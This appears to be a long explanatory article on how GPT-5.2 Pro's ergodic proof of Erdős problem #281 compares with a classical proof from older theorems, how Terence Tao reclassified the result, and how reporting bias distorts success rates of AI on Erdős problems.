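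The proof takes limits in both $k$ and $s$, and DeepSeek's wrong answer came from swapping two limits. This proof can swap them because $P_s(M_k)$ rises both when $k$ grows and when $s$ falls. For other choices of classes, the corresponding probability need not rise as $s$ falls, because a multiple of a covered integer may be uncovered. For example, the class 1 mod 9 contains 1 but not its multiple 2.

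### Solving #281 with the two theorems

The classical proof of #281 now takes a few lines. Suppose that a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis, and apply the hypothesis to the choice in which every class is 0. The set $U_\infty(0)$ of integers that no modulus divides then has density 0. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, $d(U_k(0))$ tends to 0. Given $\varepsilon>0$, choose a $k$ for which $d(U_k(0))<\varepsilon$. By Rogers' theorem,

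$$d(U_k(a))\le d(U_k(0))<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every choice } a,$$

which is the conclusion.

This proof can use all 0s for every $k$, because by Rogers' theorem no choice of congruence classes leaves a larger share of integers uncovered. The ergodic proof instead has to combine a bad choice for each $k$ into a single one. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, if the share left uncovered by all the congruences with 0s is zero, then the share left uncovered by the first $k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows.

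It also becomes much easier to tell which lists satisfy the hypothesis, since one only has to check whether the integers that no modulus divides have density 0. For the primes, these integers are just 1 and −1. A less obvious example is the list of products of two primes (4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and so on), many of which share factors. The integers that none of them divides are 1, the primes and their negatives, which together have density 0, so this list satisfies the hypothesis. The uncovered density therefore has an upper bound that tends to 0 and holds for every choice of classes. In the worst case, the uncovered density is 0.75 after the first modulus, then 0.67, 0.61 and 0.58 after the next three.

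### Why nobody had noticed

Rogers' theorem was hard to find. Halberstam and Roth printed it on pages 242 to 244 of their book and noted in a footnote that Rogers had communicated the unpublished result to them. Tao found only three papers that cite it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008. He had not known the theorem. As far as he could tell, it wasn't available online, which he thought might explain why AI tools missed it too.

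Even specialists in covering systems had missed Rogers' theorem. The 2007 paper on Tao's list is the published version of the one by Filaseta and colleagues, which settled Erdős and Graham's 1980 question about moduli between $n$ and $Cn$, for which Erdős had offered $100. It showed that such moduli must leave a fixed share of the integers uncovered once $n$ is large, and that this share can be any number below $1/C$. In the acknowledgements, Filaseta and his colleagues thank the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum for telling them about Rogers' theorem. They didn't need the theorem for their proof because it gives the largest uncovered density, and they needed the smallest.

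However, that paper states Rogers' theorem in full in one sentence of its introduction, so the statement was online long before 2026, even if the proof in the book was not. Finding it would have required searching for the largest uncovered density of a finite list, and nothing in the wording of #281 suggests doing that.

Rogers' theorem also answers part of Erdős problem #278 on Bloom's website. That problem asks for the largest density that a finite list of moduli can cover, and whether the smallest density occurs when all the $a_i$ are equal. Making them all equal only shifts the set covered when they are all 0, so a yes to the second question is equivalent to Rogers' theorem. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #278*, which reproduces the website's entry, credits the answer to a 1986 paper by R. J. Simpson. Kucheriaviy notes that Simpson proved his result independently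 of Rogers. Anyone who had combined the answer to #278 with the 1936 theorem would have had a solution to #281 without consulting *Sequences*.

Judging by its number, Problem #278 seems to come from the same 1980 survey as #280 and #281. If so, Erdős and Graham were asking for a result that had been in print for 14 years, and they may not have known or remembered it. Tao thought it "not inconceivable" that Erdős did not recall Rogers' theorem when he and Graham prepared the survey. Tao was amused that Halberstam and Roth use the theorem mainly to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős.

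Tao also emailed Tenenbaum about #281. According to Okonkwo, Tenenbaum confirmed that the two theorems settle the problem immediately, and speculated that someone had altered its wording. A harder original question would explain why Erdős posed something so close to his own theorem. The neighbouring #280 lends this slight, indirect support, since it has a simple counterexample as stated and may be misworded. But Okonkwo reports that no other version of #281 exists, so it seems more likely that Erdős forgot his theorem.

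Tao doubted that Erdős and Graham would have used ergodic tools, and he thought the same of the other people who looked at the problem, who mostly knew probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences. This may explain why nobody found the ergodic proof. It is a weaker explanation for why they missed the classical proof, which needs no ergodic theory and uses a theorem that Erdős himself had proved.

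The main reason is probably that hardly anyone had tried to solve the problem. There is little sign that specialists had worked on it and got stuck. Once Somani's announcement brought readers to the thread, one of them recognised the two theorems in about a day.

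## How the two proofs differ, and whether the model could have copied

The ergodic proof and the classical proof both first show that the uncovered density tends to 0 for a fixed choice of classes, and then find one cut-off $k$ that works for all choices. The ergodic proof uses Birkhoff's theorem for the first step and Dini's theorem for the second, while the classical proof uses the Davenport–Erdős theorem and then Rogers' theorem.

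Parts of the two proofs can be interchanged. One can apply steps 1 to 4 of the ergodic proof to the choice in which every class is 0 mod $n_i$, and then use Rogers' theorem instead of Dini's. But combining the Davenport–Erdős theorem with Dini's fails, because Dini's theorem applies only if the density tends to 0 for every choice of classes, and the Davenport–Erdős theorem covers only the choice in which every class is 0 mod $n_i$.

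### What each proof assumes

The hypothesis of #281 is about every choice of classes, but the classical proof uses it for only one. It therefore proves a stronger theorem:

$$\text{if } d(U_\infty(0))=0, \text{ then for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there is a } k \text{ with } d(U_k(a))<\varepsilon \text{ for every } a.$$

The choice of all 0s can't be replaced by an arbitrary choice. For example, if the moduli are the powers of 2, the classes 1 mod 2, 2 mod 4, 4 mod 8 and so on cover every integer except 0, yet the conclusion of #281 is false for these moduli.

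The ergodic proof needs more than this weaker assumption, because step 4 applies the hypothesis to a shifted choice, not to the original one. The Davenport–Erdős theorem fills this gap. In the language of the ergodic proof, it shows that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … visits $C(0)$, the set of profinite integers that no modulus divides, with upper density exactly $\mu(C(0))$. Birkhoff's theorem gives the corresponding fact for almost every starting point and almost any set, but 0, the starting point here, may be one of the exceptions.

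### Finding the cut-off

The classical proof also identifies the smallest $k$ that works. By Rogers' theorem, the worst-case uncovered density $\delta_k$ is $d(U_k(0))$, so this is the first $k$ for which the multiples of $n_1,\dots,n_k$ have density above $1-\varepsilon$. For any smaller $k$, choosing all 0s leaves at least $\varepsilon$ uncovered. For the products of two primes, the worst-case densities after three and four moduli are 0.61 and 0.58, so $\varepsilon = 0.6$ requires exactly four moduli.

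The ergodic proof gives no formula for $k$. Without Rogers' theorem, finding $\delta_k$ means comparing all the choices of classes for the first $k$ moduli. For the first four products of two primes there are 4 × 6 × 9 × 10 = 2,160 choices, and for the first ten there are about 136 billion. Shifting all the classes together by an integer doesn't change the density, so only 151,200 of the choices for the first ten need to be compared. Rogers' theorem reduces this to a single choice.

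Neither proof gives a bound on the number of moduli needed that depends only on $\varepsilon$, and no such bound exists. If the moduli are all the primes, the first two are enough to bring the uncovered density below 1/2. If we leave out the primes below 100, it takes about 1,300.

### Removing several classes at once

The ergodic proof works for a broader family of problems. In these, we fix a block of several remainders for each modulus $n_i$, then choose an amount $a_i$ to shift the block by before removing it. Such blocks are common in number theory. For instance, to look for pairs of primes that differ by 2, we remove both 0 and −2 modulo each small prime.

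The argument requires that shifting all the integers by $x$ turns one choice into another, and that each modulus has only finitely many choices. Both conditions still hold for shifted blocks, so the proof works almost unchanged. It shows that if every choice of shifts leaves density 0, then some $k$ works for all of them.

The classical proof doesn't extend in this way, because lining up the blocks at 0 need not be the worst case. For example, the blocks {0, 1} modulo 4 and {0, 2, 3, 6, 7} modulo 8 together cover every integer. Shifting the second block by 2 turns it into {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}, which leaves the remainders 3, 6 and 7 modulo 8 uncovered, a density of 3/8.

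One could instead treat a block as several separate classes with the same modulus. Rogers' theorem would then apply, but the bound could be very weak, because the theorem compares these classes with the case where they are all 0 mod $n_i$, and there the whole block collapses into a single class. For example, let the moduli be the first primes after 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and remove just under half of the remainders modulo each. The uncovered density roughly halves with each modulus, whatever the shifts, so it tends to 0, but the upper bound from Rogers' theorem never falls below about 0.89.

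The same contrast appears when pairs of integers $(x,y)$ replace the integers. Kucheriaviy's four-element counterexample, applied to whether $x$ and $y$ are even or odd, shows that the counterpart of Rogers' theorem is false for pairs. The ergodic proof still works if one averages over squares instead of intervals. Kucheriaviy also found that Rogers' theorem carries over to multiples in the Gaussian integers, the numbers $x+yi$ with $x$ and $y$ integers and $i^2=-1$, but fails if one allows only even $y$.

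These differences come from the tools each proof uses. Birkhoff's theorem is a general fact about averages and requires only that shifting preserves the sizes of sets. The classical proof relies on two special properties of multiples: the multiples of $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and so on are nested, and any multiple of a covered integer is also covered. Using these properties gives a stronger theorem about the original problem but makes the method harder to apply elsewhere.

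### What "rather different" establishes

After the earlier theorems were found, Tao still described GPT-5.2 Pro's proof as "rather different" from the one in the literature. The Decoder reported this, but added that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer. The two claims are compatible, because Tao compared the ergodic proof with one other proof. His judgement is good evidence that the model didn't reproduce that proof, but it doesn't rule out a different source.

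The model may have had no classical proof to copy. The two theorems were already in print, but KoishiChan seems to have been the first to combine them into an answer to #281, and did so after Somani had posted.

Rogers' theorem was hard to find, which supports the view that the model derived its proof, but less than it first appears to. The theorem's statement was already online and, more importantly, the ergodic proof doesn't use the theorem. Its obscurity makes it less likely that the model copied the classical proof, but the difference in method had already made that very unlikely. The obscurity isn't evidence about whether someone had already written down an ergodic proof.

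The better argument that the model derived the ergodic proof is that nobody in the discussion produced an earlier version, even though the announcement had prompted knowledgeable readers to look for one. But very good mathematicians can miss a relevant result, and Tao hadn't known Rogers' theorem either. An ergodic argument might also have appeared in different terms, in a paper that never mentions covering congruences or Erdős.

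One reason to doubt that the model devised the proof itself is that the techniques are standard. Haar measure, Birkhoff's theorem and compactness are textbook material, and a line of research associated with Peter Sarnak studies sieves as dynamical systems. The model had probably seen these ideas together. A routine argument is more likely to exist in some forgotten paper, but it is also easier for a model to find without one.

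### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini, on about 700 Erdős problems. For three of them (#397, #659 and #1089), the agent gave a correct solution and the team later found one in the literature. They scanned its reasoning logs and concluded that it hadn't taken the answers directly from those sources. However, it could have absorbed them indirectly, through intermediate texts or during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large collection of documents. They call the risk that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source "subconscious plagiarism".

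Such copying may leave no trace in the log. A model can produce an argument one step at a time, with false starts, and still be following something in its training data. A computer-checked proof can't show whether the argument was copied, and asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, since it has no reliable record of what that data contained.

For #281, outsiders have even less evidence than Feng's team had. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training data or show users the models' full reasoning. Somani also doesn't seem to have banned web search in his prompt, and for #397 the model had found a closely related solution online.

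Feng and colleagues also suspect that people had already found many of the AI solutions that have no known source, but never published them because they seemed unimportant. That would affect who found a result first, but it isn't evidence of copying, because a model can't learn a proof that nobody wrote down.

Even someone who watches a model solve a problem may not be able to tell how it found an idea. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes asking the model about sets of integers with a prescribed number of pairwise sums. The known construction effectively used powers of 2, which grow exponentially. The model replaced them with a well-known set that serves the same purpose with much smaller numbers. Gowers thought this replacement was obvious once the original proof was redescribed in the right way, but he found it "very hard to say" whether the model had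 redescribed it that way.

### Where #281 falls on the scale

A model's proof can fall between copying and originality. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. Gowers similarly says that much perfectly good human mathematics combines existing knowledge and proof techniques.

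Other AI solutions vary in how closely they resemble earlier work. Feng and colleagues made the comparisons for #1089, #397 and #205. In January 2026 Tao wrote that #728 had no known earlier solution, though people had found similar results proved by similar methods. For Price's April 2026 problem about sets in which no number divides another, Scientific American reported that GPT-5.4 Pro seemed to have used a totally new method for problems of that kind.

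| Problem | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|
| #1089 | A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers it |
| #397 | Nearly the same problem was in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test |
| #205 | A similar heuristic argument was in the problem's own comment thread |
| #728 | Similar results had similar proofs |
| #281 | Two theorems imply the result, but by a different method |
| Price's problem | No known precedent for the method |

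The table orders the problems by how close the known precedents are, which is not quite the same as how much each model copied. On this evidence, #281 belongs towards the recombination end. The literature already implied the result, but the model reached it by applying standard ergodic tools to a problem where nobody is known to have used them. Feng and colleagues similarly list #281 both among the AI results that proved redundant with the literature and as an autonomous resolution, a category they define as the first correct solution.

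The model almost certainly didn't recite the classical proof, and it clearly didn't invent the main tools it used. It seems most likely that it assembled the argument itself, since the argument is within a specialist's reach and nobody has identified a source, but a single unfamiliar paper could change that conclusion.

Repeated runs could make the placement more certain. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra Erdős problem #126 four times, it proved the conjecture every time. On a first look they counted three distinct arguments, though they caution that deciding when two proofs are different is subtle and subjective. Still, one memorised proof can't easily explain three different ones. A fair test for #281 would have to use GPT-5.2 Pro with web search switched off, because newer models may have learned the January 2026 proof in training.

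## How Terence Tao classified the result

Tao first listed #281 on his public wiki about AI and the Erdős problems as an open problem that AI had solved. Within about a day, after KoishiChan's comment, he moved it to the list of problems that turned out to have an earlier solution. He thought GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was correct both times.

### The wiki and its categories

Tao set up the wiki on the code-hosting site GitHub to track what AI tools were contributing. It dates from the months after October 2025, when OpenAI's announcement about ten supposedly open problems drew a rush of attention to Bloom's website.

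Two of its categories matter for #281. Section 1 is for AI results on problems that were open, as far as anyone can tell. Section 2 is for complete AI solutions to problems for which someone later found an earlier human solution. The distinction depends on the known literature, so a proof can move from Section 1 to Section 2 without changing. A Section 1 result need not be difficult or important, and its method need not be new.

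The wiki includes warnings that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that it is hard to tell an easy one from a hard one without an expert review of the literature. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao also cautions that a problem may have stood for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. This seems to apply to #281.

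A problem's "open" status is also provisional. Feng and colleagues once counted nine new autonomous solutions among their agent's answers, but ended up with four after working out what was already in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. They therefore describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, and a Section 1 listing is best read the same way.

A category also leaves out context, such as how many attempts a solution took, what the user told the model and how close the nearest known argument is. Epoch AI (2026) publishes more of this context for its later benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. It gives the model and date for each solution from its own attempts, and links to the Lean proof and full transcript where these are public. It also notes that every solution to these problems is more recent than the training data of the models it had tested by late October 2026.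 Those models could not have been trained on the new solutions, but they could still have been trained on a forgotten older one, which was the worry with #281.

### From Section 1 to Section 2

After Tao checked the proof of #281, he wrote in the problem's comment thread that he was placing it in Section 1, as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date". He was comparing #281 only with the other results in Section 1 so far, and there were very few of them. The first full solution that the community accepted as autonomous, to problem #728, was only 11 days old.

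The case for #281 looked more straightforward than the one for #728. The problem was clearly stated, the model had given a complete proof in response to a single prompt, and nobody yet knew of a similar argument in the literature. Tao probably chose his wording for these reasons, though he did not say so.

He was not calling the problem hard, since he judged it "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist". This fits a pattern that Tao had described a few days earlier, in which AI solutions with less human involvement tend to be easier or less novel. He arranged the cases so far along a spectrum:

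- AI working alone had produced short solutions that mostly followed a standard technique, often close to something already in print.
- AI tools had modified existing solutions, for instance by turning a partial solution into a full one.
- People and AI had worked together on moderately complicated and novel solutions, with AI supplying key calculations or steps.
- Mathematicians had written difficult research papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for secondary tasks such as code and pictures.

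The proof of #281 is one of the short, autonomous solutions. Tao pointed out that this pattern of short, autonomous solutions is partly a selection effect, because people can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems, which are more likely to have easy solutions.

After following up KoishiChan's references, Tao said he was moving #281 to Section 2, and added that the new proof was "still rather different from the literature proof".

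So Tao withdrew the claim that the model had been first to settle the question. He did not withdraw his finding that the proof was correct, and he repeated that its method was different. The withdrawal also had no bearing on how the model had produced the proof, since an old theorem that Somani hadn't seen is not human help.

The classical proof of #281 rests on Rogers' theorem, which belongs to the machinery of covering congruences. This contradicts Tao's earlier side remark that the machinery looks relevant to the problem but turns out not to be, which he suggested may have misled the people who looked at it. The problem was easy for someone with the right ergodic tools, and even easier for someone who knew Rogers' theorem, which appears in a 1966 book.

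### What readers heard

The first verdict spread more widely than the correction. Greg Brockman of OpenAI repeated both the verdict and the claim that there were no prior solutions when he shared Somani's news on 18 January. KoishiChan's comment came within about a day of Somani's post, so Brockman may not have known about it.

Blockchain.News published its report early on the same day and did not mention an earlier solution. Somani had written that no prior solutions had been found, which was true when he posted it, but Blockchain.News wrote that the problem had been solved "without any prior human solutions". That was false, although nobody could have known that yet.

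The Decoder included part of the update. Its item quotes the "most unambiguous instance" verdict in the present tense, then says that earlier proofs may have influenced the model and that Tao confirms the proof is "rather different". That phrase comes from the comment in which Tao moved #281 to Section 2, but the item doesn't mention the move. A reader would think that Tao still held his first view and had answered a doubt about copying.

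Other people overcorrected. Readers who don't know the categories can easily mistake "reclassified" for "refuted". In one online discussion, someone asked whether anybody had verified the proof. Another reader replied that the result had "already been walked back", and a third explained that nobody had found an error. Somebody else saw #281 still marked as unresolved in a separate database and assumed the result had been retracted, but the database was probably out of date.

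### Other problems from the same weeks

Problem #728 stayed in Section 1, but its solution is closer to earlier work than the ergodic proof of #281 is. It asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be when

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)!.$$

The wording on the website was vague, and without further conditions the question is trivial. For example, if $a=n$, the two products are identical and the gap is $b$, which can be any size. One way to exclude such cases is to require both $a$ and $b$ to be at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

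Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the problem's statement was repaired at almost the same time as the problem was solved. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that settled one interpretation of the problem. Aristotle had produced it from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Forum participants agreed on what the problem ought to say and counted his proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the agreed version. The model answered that it could, and Aristotle finished a new formal proof on 6 January. Some people thought a human had supplied a mathematical observation for this second attempt, which would have made it less than autonomous. Barreto said that nobody had, and Tao vouched for the result.

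The proof shows that the gap can be as large as any fixed multiple of $\log n$, for infinitely many $n$. It takes $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, so that the gap is $k$. The condition then becomes

$$\binom{m+k}{k}\ \text{ divides }\ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

With $k=2$, this is true for $m=5$, because 21 divides 252, and false for $m=4$, because 15 does not divide 70. The prime 3 divides 15 but not 70. Ernst Kummer proved that the exponent of a prime $p$ in $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. In base 3 the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries, so 3 does not divide 70.

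The proof therefore needs an $m$ that produces many carries in every relevant base. A carry is certain wherever a digit is at least half of $p$, and the digits of a random $m$ behave much like random digits, so having too few carries is rare. It is also rare for one of the numbers $m+1,\dots,m+k$ to be divisible by an unusually high power of $p$. Added up over all primes up to $2k$, the proportions of $m$ that fail in either way total less than 1, so some $m$ works for all these primes. Larger primes cause no problems.

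Carl Pomerance had used the same idea in 2015 to prove that for any fixed $k$, $m+k$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost every $m$. The AI proof lets $k$ grow with $m$ and replaces $m+k$ with a binomial coefficient. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his own argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote it up. The AI proof was clearly a small extension of his argument, though such an extension is easier to see after someone has announced it.

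KoishiChan also searched the literature for an earlier solution to #728 and found none. Sothanaphan notes that KoishiChan had a very good record of finding earlier solutions, so this is decent evidence that none is easy to find.

The wiki's sections depend on whether an earlier solution exists. Problem #281 is in Section 2 because published theorems implied it, although nobody knew of a proof like the model's. Problem #728 is in Section 1 because no published theorem is known to have implied it, even though the model's proof resembled Pomerance's. If the sections depended on how much of the method was already known, the two placements might well be reversed.

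The claims of new solutions to #333 and #897 lasted less time than the claim for #281, as readers found earlier solutions to both on the day of the announcement. Feng and colleagues already knew that #333 had been solved, because their agent had identified it as solved in the literature in the first half of December. They were holding back their results until they had checked all of them, so the website still listed the problem as open on Christmas Day. Their caution spared them a public correction, but Barreto would have avoided his if they had posted a note in the thread earlier.

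### Did AI solve an open problem?

The case for saying yes rests on what people knew on 17 January. #281 was open in the sense Bloom's website uses, and apparently nobody had combined the two old theorems to answer it. Erdős, who co-authored one of them, asked the question as though he did not know the answer. Any new theorem follows from things people already knew, and the work is in discovering that it does. The model did that work before anyone else is known to have done it, and without using the two theorems.

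The problem with this argument is that little work was left. When a result follows in a few lines from published theorems, mathematicians normally treat it as known, even if nobody has written the lines down. If the ergodic proof had been submitted as a solution to an open problem, a referee who knew *Sequences* would have pointed this out and asked the author to change the introduction. The classical proof also gives a stronger theorem. On this view, GPT-5.2 Pro found a new proof of a known result, which can be worth having but is a smaller achievement than solving an open problem.

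Feng and colleagues count #281 as an autonomous resolution, though their "independent rediscovery" category seems to fit it. They add that, in their experience, human-generated results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They explain the difference by saying that many of the AI solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them.

Some people care more about what the episode taught them than about how the result is classified. Two days after Somani's post, Tao published a blog post that made Rogers' theorem easier to find. In it he called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "an elegant ergodic theory argument". Specialists now know that ergodic methods can work on covering problems. One reader joked that the best way to find an old proof of a seemingly open problem is to post a new one. With #728, Tao was also more interested in the speed of writing than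 in the theorem. Within days, community members had used AI tools to turn a Lean file into readable text, fill gaps in the text and connect it to existing research.

However, this benefit depends on people reading the proof. Another reader asked what anyone gains if models settle hundreds of neglected problems and nobody reads the solutions. Problem #281 got an unusual amount of expert attention, partly because Tao had called it the clearest case so far. Far fewer people would have looked at it if the first label had been "new proof of a consequence of two old theorems".

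"A new proof of a result that older theorems already implied" seems the most accurate description. It credits the model with an argument that nobody has found elsewhere, without suggesting that the answer was beyond the existing literature. The label matters most to people who want to know whether AI can go further than published mathematics, because #281 is weaker evidence of that than it appeared to be on the first day. It is still good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro could find and write a correct proof without being shown how.

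### Clearer cases later in 2026

In spring 2026, Scientific American reported that many AI solutions to Erdős problems had turned out to be less original than they first appeared. It presented Liam Price's April result on problem #1196 as different. Prominent mathematicians had tried this problem, so it had not stayed open for lack of attention.

The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. The primes are an example. In 1935 Erdős proved that the sum of $1/(a\log a)$ over all members $a$ of a primitive set never exceeds a fixed bound, which is the same for every primitive set. For the primes, the sum is about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is large, the sum is at most slightly more than 1. No number smaller than 1 would work, because the numbers with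 exactly $k$ prime factors form a primitive set whose sum tends to 1 as $k$ grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, who later helped to rewrite the model's proof, had lowered the bound for sets with only large members to about 1.40.

The method that came out of GPT-5.4 Pro's answer uses a random walk. At each step, the walk divides the current number $n$ by one of the prime powers $p^j$ that divide it, choosing each with probability $\log p/\log n$. From 12, for instance, it goes to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.28 each, and to 4 with probability 0.44. Every number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can include at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of passing through the different members therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts from a suitably chosen, very large random number, its chance of passing through a large number $a$ is about $1/(a\log a)$, and this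 gives the conjectured bound.

This result met the test for originality much better than #281 did. Specialists who knew the literature on primitive sets had worked on the question, and they did not recognise the method. A later paper used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, problem #1217, and to give a short proof that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set, which Lichtman had first proved in 2022. People did much of this later work and also had to extract the original argument from the model's poor write-up, so Price's single prompt produced the idea more than the finished mathematics.

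The May 2026 result on the unit distance conjecture is even harder to explain by saying that nobody had tried the problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $2n$ pairs. If we shrink the grid so that points that were 5 apart are now 1 apart, most points have 12 neighbours at distance 1, because $25=5^2+0^2=3^2+4^2$, and there are about $6n$ pairs. With larger grids and better choices of distance, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, though more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

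An internal OpenAI model disproved this. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The conjecture was among the best-known problems in discrete geometry, and generations of specialists had tried to prove it. They had known since 1984 that the number of pairs is at most a constant times $n^{4/3}$, but had not managed to lower that exponent. Because specialists had studied the problem so closely, a forgotten disproof in an old book would have been very surprising.

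Agreement about correctness and novelty did not end the argument over how to treat such results. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) describes an AI result on an Erdős problem as correct but a challenge to how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone. The work on #281 was more open than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because Somani published his conversation and used a model that anyone could pay for, whereas people outside OpenAI could not run the model behind the disproof.

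## How often such attempts succeed

On 17 January 2026, the day Somani announced the proof of #281, Tao (2026) warned on social media about judging AI tools by their announced successes. Someone who uses a model on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to say so, and news of a failure is less likely to spread than news of a success. Tao called this a "strong reporting bias" and thought it heavily skews what people hear about AI and mathematics.

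Selective reporting can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and 15 succeed, a success rate of 1.5%. If people announce every success but only one in 50 failures, the public hears about 15 successes and roughly 20 failures, and the success rate appears to be 43%.

Companies also announce successes without reporting their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announcements as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI said its disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not give the size of the collection. In August 2026 it released solutions to ten more problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased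 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but he gave no number.

### A database that includes failures

Tao's post recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database that records failed attempts as well as successful ones to help establish how many are made in total. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had the idea and started the database with Mehmet Mars Seven. Most of the recorded attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro, the model that Somani used. The site also accepts answers from Google's Gemini Deep Think, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and comparable models, but not from weaker ones. The problems come from Bloom's website and from MathOverflow.

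An entry marked "solved" is one where the model claimed to have solved the problem. Nobody need have checked the answer, so by this standard DeepSeek's wrong proof of #281 would also count as "solved". What human readers made of an answer appears separately, as one of nine review labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed the answer yet |
| Flagged | Nobody has reviewed it, but someone wants to draw attention to it |
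| Incorrect | It contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
| Technicality | It fits the wording of the problem but not the intended question |
| Trivial | It follows immediately from known remarks or standard results |
| Partial | It makes some real progress but is far from a full solution |
| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| Accepted | Someone has verified it and can cite the verification |
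| Known | It reproduces a known result or counterexample |

"Accepted" is the closest of these to what people usually mean by solving an open problem. But some results could fit more than one label. The proof of #281 could count as "accepted" because it is correct, or as "trivial" or "known" because of the two older theorems.

The site's guide to the labels doesn't give the number of entries under each one. Counting the "solved" entries would only measure how often models claim success. The database can't remove reporting bias completely, because contributors decide which attempts to submit. It works best when somebody runs a model on a whole list of problems and uploads every answer.

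### What the 1–2% figure measures

Tao estimated from the database that the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two". The Decoder reported this as 1–2% in the same item as the news about #281. Tao didn't give the numbers behind his estimate. He presumably meant that, of the problems people had given to models, a model had made a real contribution to one or two percent.

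Tao noted that over 600 Erdős problems were open. A success rate of 1–2% on 600 problems gives 6 to 12 solutions, which he considered impressive. But he added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems and did not yet indicate that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

A list that Feng and colleagues compiled about two weeks later is consistent with this estimate. It contains eight problems that AI had resolved autonomously, including #281 and #728, and three that it had partly solved. This is only a rough check, because many people contributed to those 11 results and nobody knows how many attempts they made.

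If a model had a 1.5% chance of solving each problem, someone would have to try it on 46 problems for an even chance of at least one success. The actual chances vary a lot between problems.

### From 700 problems to a handful of new solutions

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. They didn't have enough experts to read 700 answers, so they relied on the agent's built-in checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary language. It marked 212 answers as potentially correct.

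People then graded these answers. Twelve were ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But only 13 of the correct answers addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

| Standard | Answers | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
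| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

The same experiment therefore gives a success rate of 9%, 1.9% or 0.3%, depending on what counts as a success. The biggest drop after the first grading came from the 50 answers that were technically correct but mathematically meaningless. Many used a valid but unintended definition, because the researchers had not given the agent the conventions that Bloom's site uses. In other cases the problem statement was faulty. For #75, the site had accurately copied the problem from one of Erdős's papers, which already contained the mistake.

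The 1.9% figure is close to Tao's estimate, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading it as a rate of successful proofs. For five of the 13 problems, the agent had only identified a solution in the literature. For three more, it found a proof, but the team later discovered an existing one. Also, nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems in the denominator were open.

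The first version of Feng and colleagues' paper counted the remaining five as new. Two were complete solutions (#652 and #1051), and the other three each solved one part of a multi-part problem. The count later fell to four, the number also given in *LeanMarathon*. The team's experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises.

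However, more than 13 of the answers may have been correct. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the agent's checker rejected, and some of them may have been right. Most of the first-round graders were not experts in the relevant areas and had to work quickly, so they may also have discarded some correct answers.

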